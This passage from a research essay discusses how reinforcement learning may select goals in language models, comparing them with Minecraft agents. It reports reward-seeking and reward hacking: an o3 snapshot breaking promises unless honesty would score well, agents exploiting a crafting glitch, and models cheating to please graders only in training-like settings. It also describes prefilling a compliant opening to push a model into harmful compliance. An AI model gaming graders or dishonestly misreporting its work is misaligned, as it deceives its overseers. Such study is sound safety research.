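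The goal could be a new one that came from the rewards, or one that the model learned from human text and reinforcement learning then selected. Many people study for the exam instead of the subject, and a model trained to predict their writing would learn how they think. The rise during training shows that the rewards strengthened the tendency, but not where it began. Højmark and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model pursued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

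In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not reproduce the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo 3's training may differ in many ways from the original model's. Still, the result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on tasks will make a language model seek reward.

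### Traits that rise without being rewarded

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that nobody rewards, provided it tends to accompany something that earns reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where $z$ is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z$ is the share of answers that have it. The factor $w$ says how much training multiplies an answer's probability before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain more.

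Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of a model's answers come from a careful character, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of a careful answer by 1.1. The share of careful answers rises to 21.6% after one round and, if nothing else changes, to about 97% after 50, even if the reward doesn't measure care. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* found that unrewarded traits rose or fell as the formula predicts. A trait that none of the possible answers displayed couldn't change.

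This formula sharpens the suggestion that reinforcement learning selected one of the purposes VPT had picked up from players. A weak wish for better tools could have grown stronger because it led to rewarded items, while kindness to Pac-Man's ghosts would weaken because it accompanies lower scores. But the formula applies to habits as well as goals, so a trait that grows stronger isn't necessarily a goal.

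Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant in the model even if it was very unlikely before training.

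If a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of practice evenly over 100 unrelated tasks, a habit that helps with only one task gets 10 rounds of practice, while working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000. The diamond-pickaxe agent had one list of rewards, so it got plenty of practice at ordinary habits of mining and crafting. It also had no text that could teach it about graders.

A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning should matter too. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a tendency that starts out stronger can grow faster than others, since a model practises what it already tends to do. Pretraining text would then have more influence than its share of the final behaviour suggests. But this is a toy model, and the large training runs that could confirm it are mostly private.

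Developers would like to influence which motive training reinforces when it rewards an action. One attempt is to ask explicitly for insecure code during training, so that the model writes it out of obedience instead of malice. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that such a request might fail when the bad behaviour is cheating for reward. The model could still cheat to please the grader, but learn to do so only in settings that resemble training. This failure could look like success until someone tested the model in a different setting.

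### Which Minecraft findings carry over

Language models resemble the Minecraft agent most directly in treating their own actions as evidence of their goals. In the house-or-tools example, an agent that happened to make a crafting table became more likely to continue as a toolmaker. Similarly, a user can start a language model's answer to a harmful request with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help", and the model becomes more likely to comply because it appears to have already agreed. A goal that depends on the preceding text in this way is easier to replace than one that a person brings to the conversation.

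The starting network probably matters for language models too. With the same rewards, VPT's foundation model learned to get as far as iron ore, while its early-game model got as far as diamonds. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining can make language models start out with different conduct, not just different skills. The toy models give a reason to expect reinforcement learning to enlarge such differences, but none of these studies trained the different versions of a language model with the same outcome rewards.

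In both cases, behaviour also followed the reward when the reward differed from what people wanted. One Minecraft agent collected points for crafting tables that didn't work, and the late o3 snapshot usually broke its promise unless it believed that honesty would score well. The mechanisms may be quite different, because the Minecraft agent could discover the glitch only by trying it, while a language model can read or reason about a grader before it acts. Phantom crafting is therefore a good reason to worry about faulty rewards, but we can't infer much from it about how a language model would exploit them.

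VPT's shortcomings on long projects apply much less to language models. Captions barely affected what VPT crafted, and its descendant STEVE-1 usually had to be told to collect logs before it could make planks. Coding assistants, by contrast, search a codebase for information they need to complete a request. We can infer little about whether a language model can pursue a goal for hours from the fact that a Minecraft agent trained by imitation rarely finished a house. We can also learn little about models that work mainly with text from an agent mistaking a villager for a tree.

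No one has yet shown, in either case, that a goal came from human demonstrators and survived reinforcement learning. Language models would allow a better test than Minecraft did. Researchers could take Tice and colleagues' four models, or larger ones made the same way, and give them identical reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They could use Højmark and colleagues' method at several points during training to measure whether each model sided with its grader or its users. If the models with good examples kept siding with users while the others moved towards the grader, the former would have learned a tendency from text that reinforcement learning did not erase. If all four moved equally far towards the grader, that would support Byrnes's view.
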